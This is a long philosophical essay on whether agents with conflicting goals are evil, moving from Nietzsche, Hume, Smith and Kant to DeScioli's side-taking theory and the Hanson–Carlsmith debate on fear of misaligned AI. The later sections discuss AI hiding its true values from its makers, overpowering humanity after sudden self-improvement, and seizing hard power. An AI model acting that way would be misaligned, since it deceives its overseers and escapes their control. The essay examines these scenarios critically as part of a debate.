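People who could not hit back developed a different pair of words. Nietzsche calls their stored-up hatred *ressentiment*, French for resentment. They first called their enemy "evil", and only then called themselves "good" for being unlike him. This enemy was the powerful man whom the older morality called good. In Nietzsche's example, lambs understandably dislike the birds of prey that carry them off. They conclude that birds of prey are evil and that whoever least resembles one must be good. The birds hold no grudge against the lambs, which are their favorite food.

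Anna is the stronger of the two, because she can close a sluice and Ben can't open it. If Nietzsche is right, she will think her own farm good and Ben's poor, and then give him little more thought. Ben will first call Anna evil, and then call good the thrift and patience he has no choice but to practise. On Nietzsche's account, Ben also assumes that Anna was free to act otherwise. Nietzsche considers this as mistaken as treating lightning as something separate from its flash that performs it.

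The distinction separates contempt for outsiders from the judgment that they are evil, which the commenter's claim treats as one attitude. Nietzsche's nobles feel the kind of contempt that Sumner described. On Nietzsche's account, it is the weaker side in a conflict that calls the other evil, so he would not expect the habit to be universal.

His evidence for this is thin, consisting mostly of word derivations and a sweeping interpretation of ancient history in which Rome stands for one morality and Judea for the other. Also, a judgement with an unflattering origin can still be true. Ben may resent Anna bitterly and still be right that she is treating him cruelly.

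### Judging from a point of view that others can share

A century before Nietzsche, David Hume denied in *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751) that condemning someone morally is just a stronger way of calling him an enemy. A man who calls another his enemy, rival or adversary speaks "the language of self-love", Hume writes, and expresses feelings that arise from his own situation. When he calls the other man vicious, odious or depraved, he speaks another language and expects everyone who hears him to agree, so he must set aside his private situation and choose a point of view he shares with others.

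If "vicious" meant only "in Ben's way", Ben could not expect to win a stranger's agreement by using it, because the stranger has no reason to share his wish for the water. Ben has to mention something the stranger would also dislike, for example that Anna floods an ornamental pond while her neighbour's crops die. Hume thinks the stranger will respond because people have some feeling for the welfare of others. This feeling is often weaker than self-interest, but it leads everyone to approve and disapprove of the same things.

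He also observes that we approve of an adversary's brave or generous act even though it harms our interests. If "good" named what the speaker wants, nobody could sincerely admire an enemy.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, Hume still bases moral distinctions on feeling, specifically the approval and disapproval of people who contemplate a trait or an action, though scholars dispute exactly what he meant. Like Hobbes, he thinks objects contain no good or evil apart from people's responses to them, but he disagrees with Hobbes about whose responses count. *Hume's Ethics* (2023) quotes another of his requirements, that we judge an act only as a sign of a lasting quality of character. By that standard, Ben can learn little from one summer's irrigation about whether Anna is vicious.

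On Hume's account, then, it is a mistake to conclude that an agent is evil because it is misaligned. Misalignment is a reason to call the agent an enemy, but calling it evil requires a different kind of reason. The experiments on self-interest bias suggest that people still often make a mild form of this mistake when they excuse those who benefit them.

A speaker may also believe that everyone would agree with him when he has considered only his own side. Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) gives a detailed account of how to correct this mistake. Smith compares moral judgement to eyesight. A huge landscape seen through a window looks smaller than the pane, and we know its real size only because we can imagine standing somewhere else. In the same way, our own interests look larger to us than other people's. To compare them properly, we must view both from the position of a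 third person who has no particular connection with either side. Smith calls this imagined judge the impartial spectator.

In the case of the stream, that means someone who owns neither farm. Such a person sees two harvests at risk and has no reason to prefer Anna's just because it is hers. Who began irrigating first, who has more mouths to feed and who could survive a bad year might all count. Smith writes that when we see a man in a rage, we also see the danger to those he is angry with and are inclined to side with them, so an onlooker doesn't simply adopt the feelings of the angrier party. If Ben storms up to the sluice shouting that Anna is evil, he may well lose the sympathy he had.

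Smith believed that people learn to correct for their position so easily that they hardly notice doing it. But students in the library study judged like an impartial spectator only when their own fines were not at stake. That result fits better with Smith's observation that moral feelings are most easily corrupted when an indulgent, partial spectator is nearby and the impartial one is far away. In his example of two nations at war, each citizen is surrounded by compatriots who approve of his hostility, while the neutral nations are too distant to influence him. Smith considered faction and fanaticism the worst corrupters of moral feelings.

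Both accounts depend on a third party whom each side could accept. Hume appeals to a feeling that human beings share, and Smith's spectator has no tie to either side. In a conflict between humanity and a machine, every human onlooker has a tie to one side.

### Putting self-love before the moral law

Immanuel Kant comes close to reversing the commenter's claim in *Religion within the Limits of Reason Alone* (1793). He calls an agent evil if she lets her own wants decide what she may do, whether or not anyone else's goals conflict with hers.

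Kant holds that every human being has two kinds of motive. One is self-love, the wish to be happy and get what one wants. The other is respect for the moral law, which requires people to act only on principles that they could want everyone to follow. A good person puts the law first and pursues her own happiness only as far as the law permits, while a bad person obeys the law only when it suits her. So Anna is not evil for wanting the water, or even for taking it, if she would accept the same principle with the farms exchanged. If she would take it regardless, Kant would say she has ranked the motives wrongly, even if plentiful rain meant that she never harmed Ben.

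First Things' *Radical Evil* explains that Kant believed this propensity is found in the whole human species, alongside an original predisposition to good. That is close to the commenter's low opinion of humanity, but Kant denies that human beings ever do wrong simply because it is wrong, which he thought would make them devils. They do wrong for ordinary things like money, comfort or water. *Kant and Religion* (2020) adds that for Kant evil can never be fully intelligible. People have reasons for doing wrong, but never good enough ones, because the moral motive always has the better claim.

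So two parties may both be good even though their goals conflict. Two parties whose goals match perfectly may also both be evil, for instance if Anna and Ben agree to divert a third farmer's supply. Kant would not call a being evil if it had no grasp of the moral law, however much damage it did, because it could not rank that law below its other motives.

### Expressing an attitude

In the twentieth century, several philosophers tried to keep what seemed right in subjectivism while answering Moore. Their view, now called expressivism, is that moral sentences express attitudes rather than report them. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), compared calling a theft wrong to describing it in a tone of horror. The tone adds no fact, but it shows how the speaker feels. Charles Stevenson added that people also use moral words to influence their listeners. In his early analysis, "this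 is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well".

Anna and Ben can now disagree even if they accept all the same facts about rainfall, crops and sluices. They have opposed attitudes to Anna's use of the water, and each is trying to change the other's. Stevenson called this "disagreement in attitude". Anna can also say, without contradicting herself, that she wants the whole stream but that it would be wrong to take it. She is expressing a wish and her disapproval of acting on it.

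Under expressivism, the claim that misaligned agents are evil is neither true nor false by definition. It would be trivially true if "evil" meant "opposed to me", but the word does not mean that. Someone who makes the claim expresses a readiness to condemn everyone who opposes him, and whether to share that attitude is a moral question.

There are good reasons not to share this view. R. M. Hare, whose theory is closely related, held that anyone who makes a moral judgement must be willing to make the same one about every case that is alike in all relevant respects, including cases where the roles are reversed. If Ben condemns Anna merely for having a goal that conflicts with his, he must also condemn himself, since his goal conflicts with hers just as much. He can avoid this by finding a further difference between them, such as her waste or her indifference to his family, but then he is no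 longer condemning her merely for having a conflicting goal. Hare recognised that a fanatic who is willing to be condemned in turn can still pass this test.

Simon Blackburn, a later expressivist, argued that the theory can also make sense of the claim that cruelty would be wrong even if everyone approved of it. In his view, someone who says this expresses disapproval of cruelty in all circumstances, including imaginary ones where her own attitudes have changed. An expressivist can therefore endorse Hume's shared point of view and Smith's spectator as good ways to judge, but that endorsement is itself an attitude.

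The best-known objection to expressivism concerns logic. Suppose someone says, "If draining the stream is wrong, paying your son to drain it is wrong too." The speaker has not condemned draining the stream. If we add that draining it is wrong, it follows that paying your son to do it is wrong, which requires "wrong" to mean the same thing in both premises. Peter Geach raised this problem in the 1960s, and expressivists have offered many solutions, but none has won general agreement.

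If Stevenson was right that people use moral words to press listeners to share their attitudes, it matters who is listening. When Ben tells the whole valley that Anna is evil, he is asking the neighbours to turn against her too.

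## The view that moral condemnation is a way of taking sides

Calling Anna evil can help Ben by turning the valley against her. Some researchers think this is why people condemn their opponents. In their view, the habit of favouring one's own side and condemning the other is a strategy that helped people's ancestors survive and have children, whether or not they knew they were using it. These researchers do not think the habit is an error of judgement or follows from what "good" and "evil" mean.

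Favouritism and condemnation need separate explanations, because a person can help her friends without condemning anyone else. The political scientists Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod offered an explanation of favouritism in *The Evolution of Ethnocentrism* (2006), and the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban later offered one of condemnation.

### How favouritism can evolve

Hammond and Axelrod built a computer simulation in which simple agents live on a 50-by-50 grid. Each agent has one of four colours, which marks its group. One rule determines whether it helps neighbours of its own colour, and another determines whether it helps neighbours of any other colour. Together, the two rules allow four strategies. Ethnocentric agents help only their own colour, humanitarian agents help everyone, selfish agents help nobody, and traitorous agents help only other colours.

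The grid starts empty, and each period has four stages:

1. One new agent, with a random colour and random rules, arrives on a random empty site.
2. Every agent starts with a 12 per cent chance of reproducing and then meets its neighbours, of which it can have up to four. Helping a neighbour lowers the helper's chance by 1 percentage point and raises the neighbour's by 3.
3. Each agent reproduces with the resulting probability if there is an empty site next to it. The offspring inherits its parent's colour and rules, but each of these three traits has a 0.5 per cent chance of mutating.
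4. Each agent has a 10 per cent chance of dying.

Two neighbours do better if both help than if neither does, but each does best by accepting help and giving none. Hammond and Axelrod ran the simulation ten times, for 2,000 periods each time. Despite the incentive to be selfish, 76 per cent of the agents were ethnocentric over the last 100 periods, compared with the 25 per cent or so expected if the strategies had made no difference.

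Selfish agents fail because offspring settle next to their parents. A selfish agent soon has selfish neighbours, and none of them gets help. Humanitarians do much better. One with four humanitarian neighbours gains 12 points from their help and loses 4 by helping them, which gives it a 20 per cent chance of reproducing. But an ethnocentric agent in the middle of its own group does just as well. The two strategies therefore differ only where groups meet, which happens more often as the grid fills up.

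Suppose a group of humanitarians borders a group of ethnocentric agents of another colour, and each agent on the border has two neighbours from each group. A humanitarian there helps all four neighbours and gets help from two, so its chance of reproducing is 12 + 6 − 4 = 14 per cent. An ethnocentric agent helps two and gets help from four, so its chance is 12 + 12 − 2 = 22 per cent. When agents on the border die, ethnocentric offspring are therefore more likely to replace them. The spread of ethnocentric agents does not make the population better off, because an agent on a border between two ethnocentric groups has a 16 per cent chance of reproducing, compared with 20 per cent on a border between two humanitarian groups.

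In *The Geography of Ethnocentrism*, Andrew Bausch (2015) removed the groups from Hammond and Axelrod's model and found that more cooperation evolved without them, so ethnocentrism is not what makes the agents cooperate. He also found that the model's results are sensitive to its assumptions about geography. The model still shows that helping only one's own kind can spread when agents carry visible markers and their offspring stay close by.

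This result is interesting because the agents are so simple. Shultz, Hartshorn and Kaznatcheev point out in *Why Is Ethnocentrism More Common Than Humanitarianism?* that people often suppose ethnocentrism relies on complex social cognition and learning, and these agents have neither. For the same reason, the model cannot explain why anyone would call an outsider evil. An ethnocentric agent withholds help from outsiders, but it has no way to attack them and no opinion of them. Even real attacks on outsiders need not involve condemnation. For example, fire ant workers kill queens that lack a particular gene, presumably without judging them morally.

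### Why bystanders judge acts

DeScioli (2016), in *The side-taking hypothesis for moral judgment*, asks the reader to imagine being alone on a desert island when a hulking man demands their food and threatens to kill them. Telling him that his threats are wrong would offer little protection. But if there were fifty other people on the island, a persuasive moral argument might bring dozens of armed defenders. This explains why a victim would make the accusation, but not why the other fifty people would care, which is harder to explain.

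In *A solution to the mysteries of morality* (2013), DeScioli and Kurzban answer that condemnation guides bystanders to choose the same side as each other. Suppose that, in the dispute over the stream, Anna and Ben have fifty neighbours, most of whom trade with both farms or are related to both families. If the neighbours divide evenly, 625 pairs of them end up on opposite sides. A split of 45 to 5 puts 225 pairs on opposite sides, and there are none if everyone takes the same side. Each neighbour therefore has a reason to join whichever side the others are joining.

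They could all side with Anna, the more powerful farmer. That avoids a fight, but if she learns that the others will always back her, she can take anyone's water next. If they instead side with their own friends and relatives, the camps are likely to be similar in size, and a quarrel over a sluice may grow into a feud. DeScioli cites ethnographic research on small societies without strong policing, where trivial squabbles have grown into brawls among hundreds of people.

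The neighbours can avoid both dangers by siding against whoever did something wrong. If they agree that nobody may dam a stream, they all oppose Anna when she dams one, and they all oppose Ben when he dams another the following year. No one gains permanent power over the rest, because the neighbours choose sides based on what each farmer did rather than who the farmer is.

The theory therefore predicts some impartiality. A neighbour who is Anna's cousin must be willing to condemn her, or at least appear willing, or people will split into rival families. This prediction is hard to reconcile with the view that people simply call whatever suits them "good". It fits the finding that Polish and British participants, on average, judged a compatriot no more leniently than a foreigner. But DeScioli also says that people still side with the powerful and with their friends, and that different areas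 of life may work differently. This makes the theory difficult to refute, because researchers can attribute impartiality to moral judgement and favouritism to alliances.

Much of DeScioli's evidence is against the rival view that morality evolved to promote cooperation. If it had, he argues, people would care mainly about consequences. Yet many people think it wrong to kill one person to save five, and people condemn practices that do little harm or even some good, such as lending money at interest. To test whether the reluctance to kill is just a crude form of altruism, DeScioli, Kurzban and a colleague asked participants about killing a brother to save five brothers and about killing a stranger to save five strangers. Participants were more willing to kill the brother. If concern for the victim were holding them back, they should have been less willing to kill a brother than a stranger.

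These findings count against a simple cooperative theory, but they do not show that moral judgement evolved to coordinate bystanders. Other researchers still connect morality with cooperation. *Evolution and the Possibility of Moral Progress*, a book chapter, traces moral systems back to the upper Palaeolithic or earlier because people then foraged together and coordinated in war, which would be hard to explain without shared norms. DeScioli's theory also has difficulty explaining the content of moral rules. He says that a rule against stealing and a rule against refusing to share would coordinate bystanders equally well, even though they may condemn opposite parties to the same dispute. If only agreement mattered, at least a few societies would probably be indifferent to the unprovoked killing of their own members. Something else, perhaps the benefits of cooperation, must favour certain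 rules over others.

The theory has mixed implications for the LessWrong commenter's claim. Ben cannot rally the neighbours merely by saying that Anna's goals differ from his. He has to accuse her of an act they already regard as wrong. But he can try to persuade them to adopt a rule that makes her act wrong. DeScioli describes moral debates as fights over how fights will be settled, and people have an obvious interest in winning these debates.

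### Choosing the rule that pays

In *Equity or equality?* (2014), DeScioli, Massenkoff and colleagues tested whether people's moral principles follow their interests. Participants worked in pairs to earn a cash reward by transcribing text. The Typist transcribed three paragraphs and the Checker only one, and the Typist then divided the money. The Typist would earn more from a division by effort than from an equal split. Both rules can be reasonably defended, so each partner could argue for the one that paid them more.

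Participants preferred the rule that paid them more and judged it fairer and more moral. Typists leaned towards rewarding effort and Checkers towards equality. Their opinions shifted within minutes, as they learned their roles. DeScioli told The Statesman, Stony Brook University's student newspaper, that the researchers had suspected people might be "moral chameleons".

In the last experiment, both partners transcribed one paragraph, so the Typist could no longer claim a larger share for doing more work. According to Newswise's *People change their moral values to benefit themselves over others*, 78 per cent of Typists then split the money equally, and their moral judgements no longer shifted to favour their interests. DeScioli and his co-authors conclude that people want to benefit themselves and to persuade others that they are right to do so.

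This limit counts against the idea that people automatically treat what is good for them as good. Although Typists still benefited from a larger share in the last experiment, they did not come to see it as fairer. They seem to have needed a principle that someone else might accept. But the result does not establish that this need evolved to recruit bystanders, because no bystanders were present, and people who merely want to think well of themselves would also need a principle.

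Ben and Anna could each easily find such a rule. Anna can say that those who work the most land should have the most water, Ben can say that every household should have the same amount, and both can be sincere. Neither has yet called the other evil, and the experiment did not ask participants what they thought of a partner who favoured the other rule.

### Treating a moral claim as objective

Once people have chosen a principle, they can also show how firmly they hold it by insisting that anyone who disagrees must be wrong. This insistence reflects moral objectivism, the view that when two parties disagree about a moral question, at least one is mistaken. A moral relativist holds that both can be right by their own standards. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Signaling (in)tolerance* that people take these positions partly to signal whether they will tolerate disagreement.

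In their first two studies, each with about 200 Americans, participants read someone's supposed answer to the question of whether both sides of a moral disagreement can be correct. They rated a relativist as more tolerant, more empathic and of better moral character than an objectivist, and as a more desirable neighbour, friend or colleague. They also thought the objectivist was more likely to regard anyone who disagreed as a bad person.

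The third study tested what matters most for taking sides, whether the person agrees with you. Each of 440 participants gave opinions on four moral issues, drawn from a set of 44, and then rated 16 people who agreed or disagreed with them. Participants again rated relativists as having better character when the person disagreed with them, but they rated objectivists higher when the person agreed. This suggests that people welcome firmness in an ally but fear it in an opponent. Objectivists gained most on issues that included racial discrimination and shooting into a crowd.

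In a fourth study, Moss and colleagues asked 352 people how they would answer if they wanted to look good to someone else. Participants chose relativism more often when that person disagreed with them than when the person agreed. In the case of disagreement, 67 per cent said it was more important to appear tolerant than committed to their values, compared with 21 per cent in the case of agreement.

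But people may know how to make a good impression without acting on that knowledge. The fifth study was the only one that directly tested whether people adjust their stance to their audience without being told to. Moss and colleagues told some of the 1,094 participants that a future participant who agreed or disagreed with them would read their answers. This made no detectable difference to the position they took, though they may not have cared what an anonymous reader they would never meet thought of them. There is therefore strong evidence that others read objectivism as a signal, but only weak evidence that people adopt it to send one.

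Moss and colleagues also discuss an experiment that closely resembles the commenter's scenario. In 2011, Hagop Sarkissian and colleagues asked people about moral disagreements with a member of their own culture, with a warrior from a remote tribe, and with an alien whose only value was making pentagons. People were more willing to say that both sides could be right when the disagreement was with the warrior or the alien. Moss and colleagues suggest that people may be more tolerant of those who are very different from them. Later researchers challenged the result, arguing that participants probably assumed such distant beings did not fully understand the acts in question. On either interpretation, participants did not treat a being with utterly foreign values as especially wicked. However, the being posed no threat to them, and a threat might have changed their answers.

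### Attachment without hostility

Even if evolution gave people a tendency to favour their own side, they would not necessarily be hostile to everyone else. The social psychologist Marilynn Brewer made this objection in *The Psychology of Prejudice* (1999), in response to Sumner's view that loyalty within a group and contempt for outsiders develop together. Brewer argued that they are separate, and that much discrimination happens because people give their own group help, trust and sympathy that they do not extend to others.

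Her evidence included a survey of 30 ethnic groups in East Africa she had carried out with Donald Campbell. The groups generally thought well of themselves, but the correlation between how highly they rated themselves and how much distance they kept from outsiders was close to zero. She also cited laboratory experiments in which people gave their own group larger rewards than another group, but were much less inclined to give the other group larger penalties.

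Hammond and Axelrod's agents illustrate Brewer's distinction, because all they do to outsiders is decline to help them. When there isn't enough to go round, favouring one's own side can still do as much damage as hostility. If Anna keeps the water for her own family in a drought, Ben's crops die whether she hates him or has never thought about him. But favouritism and hostility imply different things about Anna's opinion of Ben, and the commenter's claim is about that opinion.

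Brewer described conditions in which attachment tends to turn into hostility, such as competition for the same resources, a perceived threat to the group, leaders who gain support by stirring up fear of outsiders, and the belief that one's own moral rules are absolute. A group that regards its customs as merely its own can be indifferent to people who live differently, but a group that thinks its rules bind everyone will see those people as breaking them. This is consistent with Moss and colleagues' finding that people expect reproach from objectivists. If Brewer is right, a difference in goals leads to condemnation when it comes with a threat or a claim to universal moral authority, and often has no effect otherwise.

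### Whether the origin of a judgement makes it wrong

Suppose DeScioli is right, and Ben condemns Anna because condemning rivals helped his ancestors win disputes. As with Nietzsche's account of resentment, that origin would not make Ben's accusation false, but it could affect how much we should trust it.

People can generally trust their eyes to judge the distance to a cliff edge, partly because ancestors who misjudged it were likely to fall. On DeScioli's theory, bystanders benefited from reaching the same moral judgment as other bystanders, whether or not that judgment was correct. A valley would avoid a feud by unanimously condemning Anna for taking the water, or by unanimously condemning Ben for interfering with her sluice. Their unanimity would therefore be poor evidence that the person they condemned had done wrong, though it would not be evidence of innocence either. To find out whether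 Anna did wrong, someone would have to look at what she did and consider whether the rule against it is a good one.

A strategy's success also doesn't make it right to follow. In *Morality*, an essay published by the Center for Humans and Nature, DeScioli ranks morality "among the most selfish, coercive, backstabbing, and destructive adaptations". He contrasts it with altruism, which he considers older and kinder. One can accept his biology but dispute this verdict, since the same capacity lets bystanders side with a weak victim against a powerful bully. The verdict is itself a moral judgement, and DeScioli presumably doesn't regard it as merely a bid for allies.

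Some philosophers go much further and ask whether evolution undermines human values altogether, but this section needs only a more limited conclusion. An evolutionary explanation can give people a reason to check whether their condemnation of an opponent is justified, but they have to examine the opponent to find out. The same applies to the economist Robin Hanson's evolutionary explanation of why people dislike AI, since people could have evolved to distrust strangers and still be facing a dangerous one.

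## The charge that fear of misaligned AI is prejudice

Hanson's evolutionary explanation is part of a longer argument that much of the fear of misaligned AI is prejudice. Hanson, who worked in AI research before he became an economist, says that people "other" AI systems, treating them as alien and suspect because they are different, much as people have often treated foreigners. He thinks this makes people overestimate the danger.

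In spring 2023, Hanson was trying to understand why the two sides in the debate about AI risk kept talking past each other. In a forecasting study, the median AI expert had put the chance that AI would leave fewer than 5,000 people alive by 2100 at 3.9 per cent, while the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record of predicting events, had put it at 0.38 per cent. Hanson had heard a rumour that the forecasters also debated nuclear weapons, bioterrorism and carbon emissions, and that long discussion failed to close the gap only on AI. He recorded more than a dozen conversations with people of varied opinions. *AI Risk Convo Synthesis* concludes that the best single explanation of their disagreements was how much each of them othered the AIs.

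### Descendants who were never going to be aligned

In *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, written that April, Hanson assumes that human culture is highly malleable and that over the last 100,000 years it has changed about as fast as technology and the economy. He also expects technology and the economy to change more than fifty times faster within a century or so. If he is right, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours. Some of us may live to come into conflict with them, and they will be the stronger side. These descendants would therefore be misaligned by the standard that people apply to AI.

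Hanson thinks people come to new values more by adapting to their circumstances than by reasoning. The game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases several of the conversations in *Tales from the Drift Wars*. In one, Hanson says that foragers who took up farming acquired values that suited it. As people grew richer, he says, they partly reverted to forager values. They still accept hierarchy and obedience at work, but in their free time they enjoy travel, art and promiscuity, as foragers did.

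Later generations also displace earlier ones. They grow more capable, accumulate wealth and take over positions of power, usually peacefully but sometimes by revolution. Hanson asks why anyone should worry more about AIs doing this than about humans doing it.

In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), an essay for Quillette, Hanson rejects one possible answer to the charge, which is that AIs would be far stranger than any human descendant. He argues that companies will build AIs to fill roles designed for people, so the AIs will have to think and act roughly as people do. He also argues that makers and customers will roughly choose the values that AIs act on, and will keep testing for bad behaviour because they are usually the ones harmed when something goes wrong. In the conversations Lantz paraphrases, Hanson compares this to bringing up children, who acquire adult values after years of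 pressure to act as though they already had them.

Another possible answer is that humans restrain themselves out of sympathy and conscience, which AIs may lack. Hanson thinks these play a minor part. Working adults could kill all the retired people and take their property, and he doesn't believe affection stops them. The law would punish them, others would disapprove, and whoever started one such seizure would have to fear being the victim of the next. He expects the same incentives to restrain AIs. These incentives might not restrain a single AI that suddenly improved itself until it could overpower everyone, but he puts the probability of that well below 1 per cent.

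Hanson concludes that future AIs will be more like us than people expect, and future humans less like us. If both claims are true, people who fear AIs much more than they fear their own great-grandchildren must have some other reason, which he thinks is partiality. He does support some precautions, such as making developers liable for harm from runaway AI and selling people insurance that pays out if robots suddenly take most jobs.

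### Where the partiality might come from

In *Partiality*, a recorded Minds Almost Meeting discussion with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson describes partiality as favouring something because of one's identity or allegiances, when neither self-interest nor efficiency is a reason to. People can be partial to their nation, their gender or a style of art. He thinks partiality between humans and AI is almost the strongest there is.

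Hanson's explanation is evolutionary. People have long preferred to associate with those who resemble them, which makes sense, he wrote on his blog *Overcoming Bias*, because such associations tend to be more productive. Evolution therefore made people partial to certain groupings, which he calls fertile factions. But people overgeneralise, favouring their own side in proportion to how different the other side feels, and AI feels about as different as anything can.

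Hanson thinks the rule goes wrong when a civilisation expands into new territory. He imagines someone who wants to stop people leaving Earth because those who leave will grow rich and dominate the solar system. He says this makes no evolutionary sense, because everyone's genes are on Earth now and anyone's could spread from it. He thinks of AI as a similar expansion into a larger space of possible minds.

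The comparison is imperfect because settlers on Mars would carry human genes and an AI would not. A person who cared only about spreading human genes would therefore have good reason to resist an AI that took land or energy from humans. Hanson counts other things as inheritance, and he expects AIs to keep arguing about Plato and Aristotle and to care about the answer. Whether that is enough depends on what a person wants to preserve.

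### Whether the fearful opinions go together for another reason

Hanson's main evidence is that certain opinions tend to occur together. He reports that people who worry most about AI expect its values to differ more from ours and to change further and faster. They expect AIs to be more selfish, more deceptive and better at organising a revolt, and they place less moral value on whatever AIs experience. They also think better of humans, expecting human values to stay close to some unchanging core and attributing to goodwill the peace that Hanson attributes to law and competition. He argues that these correlations would be puzzling unless partiality were an important cause.

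Some opinions about AI go together because each follows fairly naturally from the one before. Suppose a woman believes that training shapes how an AI behaves but does not determine what it wants. She will expect its values to be strange, and expect it to hide them while its makers can still change them. She will therefore expect trouble once it is powerful, and want strict controls before then. She needs no special loyalty to humans to hold all these opinions, and someone who rejects her starting point will tend to reject the rest.

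That belief does not explain why she would also attribute peace among humans to goodwill. But if she thinks behaviour generally depends more on inner values than on incentives, she will trust humans more than Hanson does and AIs less. Two debatable beliefs would then explain most of the pattern.

A reader of Hanson's blog suggested another common cause. Many people who fear AI may doubt that AIs will have any values at all, and think of AI as something like grey goo, imagined tiny machines that mindlessly copy themselves until they have consumed everything. If AI is like that, its triumph would leave nobody to value anything, rather than replace human values with different ones. Hanson's opponents would then place little moral value on AI experience because they expect AIs to have none. The reader acknowledged that people have often said such things about other tribes and been wrong.

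People also like their opinions to fit together. *Motivated reasoning, confirmation bias, and AI risk theory* lists this bias towards coherence as a source of confirmation bias, along with differing prior beliefs and motivated reasoning, in which people believe what they would like to be true. Any of these could make a person's opinions fit together, whether or not that person fears AI.

Shared arguments therefore explain the correlation about as well as partiality does. Hanson accepts that causation can run either way between seeing differences and othering. He relied on his impression of the conversations and did not measure anyone's partiality. A researcher could measure it separately, perhaps by asking people how much they care about the welfare of an AI they know to be harmless, and then test whether their answers predict fear better than their beliefs about training do.

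Partiality may better explain fear among the general public, most of whom have probably not studied the arguments. Hanson cites a YouGov survey of 20,810 American adults in which 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

### Differences that justify fear

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), agrees with Hanson that people who worry about AI are afraid of something different from themselves that they cannot control, but he denies that this fear is always a vice. Suppose that you don't like to murder people and Bob does. If Bob is about to gain great power, you have good reason to fear him and try to restrain him, because he is different from you. Carlsmith adds that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for murderous ones, so anyone making this judgement should be wary.

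He also thinks Hanson misdescribes his opponents. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, is willing to care about the welfare of AIs if they can feel, and does not object to their running on silicon. This is hard to reconcile with Hanson's suggestion that some people simply recoil from a "metal mind". Yudkowsky might still be partial in some other way, but his fear does not seem to come from contempt.

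According to Carlsmith, Hanson's conclusion depends on the claim that AIs are no more likely than future humans to commit mass murder or to leave the future worthless. If that is false, it is reasonable to fear AIs more than future humans. Carlsmith finds the claim under-argued in two ways.

Carlsmith says Hanson moves too quickly from the premise that companies will train AIs to fit into the human economy to the conclusion that the AIs will have similar values. An AI could fit in without sharing human values, just as a con artist may fit into an office better than an honest clerk. When a user posted Hanson's *What are reasonable AI fears* on LessWrong, one reader objected that current methods cannot even roughly choose an AI's values. Another replied that GPT-4 was clearly better aligned than the raw model had reportedly been before further training. That improvement is good evidence that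 developers can shape what a system does in familiar situations, but Carlsmith's doubt is about what it would do if nobody could correct it.

Carlsmith also questions whether laws will keep protecting people if AIs hold most of the hard power. Retired people have votes and relatives, and most workers expect to retire, so workers have a stake in the rule that protects retirees. AIs would not expect to become human, but they might expect newer AIs to displace them, and so could want a rule against robbing the obsolete. Hanson's warning about the next seizure would then apply to them too. Like Hobbes's reply to the fool, that warning works only while no party is strong enough to feel safe without the rule.

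### What the ancient Greeks would have wanted

Hanson points out that his opponents' own values are the product of drift. People today are glad that the ancient Greeks did not fix the values of everyone who came after them, so perhaps they should not try to fix the values of their own successors, human or artificial.

Carlsmith replies that nearly everyone is glad to have the values they have. If a mistake filled the future with beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, those beings would also be glad that we had not interfered, but their approval would not show that we were right to let it happen. He proposes asking instead whether the Greeks would be glad that they did not control our values, once they had learned the relevant facts and thought the matter through.

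One traditional answer is that they would. If someone explained to Aristotle why slavery is wrong, he might come to agree. Preventing its abolition would then have been a mistake by his own standards. On this view, the Greeks had good reason to leave the future open, because later people would discover things they would have wanted to know.

Hanson can't easily give this answer, because he denies that reasoning has had much to do with how values changed. If values have drifted so far that the Greeks would hate the result even after full reflection, they had a reason to prevent the drift. Following their example would mean accepting a future that we would hate even on reflection, and Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

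It is hard to know how the Greeks would react. In Lantz's paraphrase, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz tells Hanson that most people from the past would come to endorse most modern values, including the rejection of slavery. Hanson replies that they would dislike how modern people have abandoned the old gods, neglect their family lineage, answer back to authority, put romance before family duty and treat nature as something to command. Mowshowitz thinks much of the old religion was a practical bargain, so a Greek who learned that worshipping Apollo brought no benefits might stop minding that people had abandoned him. But both agree that most people who saw the world of a billion years from now would at first find it repellent.

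The AI researcher Katja Grace suggests to Hanson that only the surface has changed, and that underneath people have always valued things like happiness. Hanson answers that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. He also asks how much counts as surface. Someone might accept losing a favourite song if hip hop survived, losing hip hop if music survived, and even losing music if people still enjoyed something as complex and demanding. He sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace replies that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. This answers the charge of prejudice fairly well, since it applies equally to human and artificial successors, but it doesn't settle which level she values.

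Carlsmith criticizes Hanson but concedes that if human values would drift until the future was worthless to us, people who care about the future would have a reason to control their human descendants as well as AIs. He is uneasy about that and thinks anyone who works on alignment should be too. Creating one kind of person instead of another is not brainwashing, because no existing person's mind is changed. But he notes that training an AI does not look like creating a mind from scratch, so it raises a more serious worry about brainwashing.

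### Other people as paperclippers

The next essay in the series, *An even deeper atheism*, applies the usual argument for fearing AI to human beings. A common example in that argument is the "paperclipper", an AI that would turn everything it could reach into paperclips. The argument relies on Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that a future shaped by goals even slightly different from ours might contain almost nothing we would value.

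The reasoning is about pursuing a goal to its extreme. Suppose that one measure of a good world is correct and another is slightly wrong. The two give similar scores to most familiar options, so choosing the option that scores highest on the wrong measure usually gives a good result. But a superintelligence can choose from far more options. Among these, the two measures may give very different scores, and the option that scores highest on the wrong one may be no better than an option picked at random.

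This argument applies to humans as well as machines. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Both would fund many of the same hospitals, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians might fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians might empty it of life. Carlsmith has friends who would happily repeat one perfect experience forever, or live in a machine that simulated a wonderful life. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of futures that have lost all their value, so by this reasoning he would count Carlsmith's friends as paperclippers.

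A thoroughly suspicious person could distrust everyone else, and then even her own future self, who might read a book and come away with slightly different values. Carlsmith calls this a deeper atheism because it extends to other people the distrust that Yudkowsky reserves for nature and raw intelligence. Neither he nor Yudkowsky accepts it. Carlsmith thinks a great many people would use power over the future to create something far better than paperclips, and that people may converge on similar values when they reflect. But anyone who relies on that convergence has to give evidence for it and explain why AIs trained on human behaviour would not converge too.

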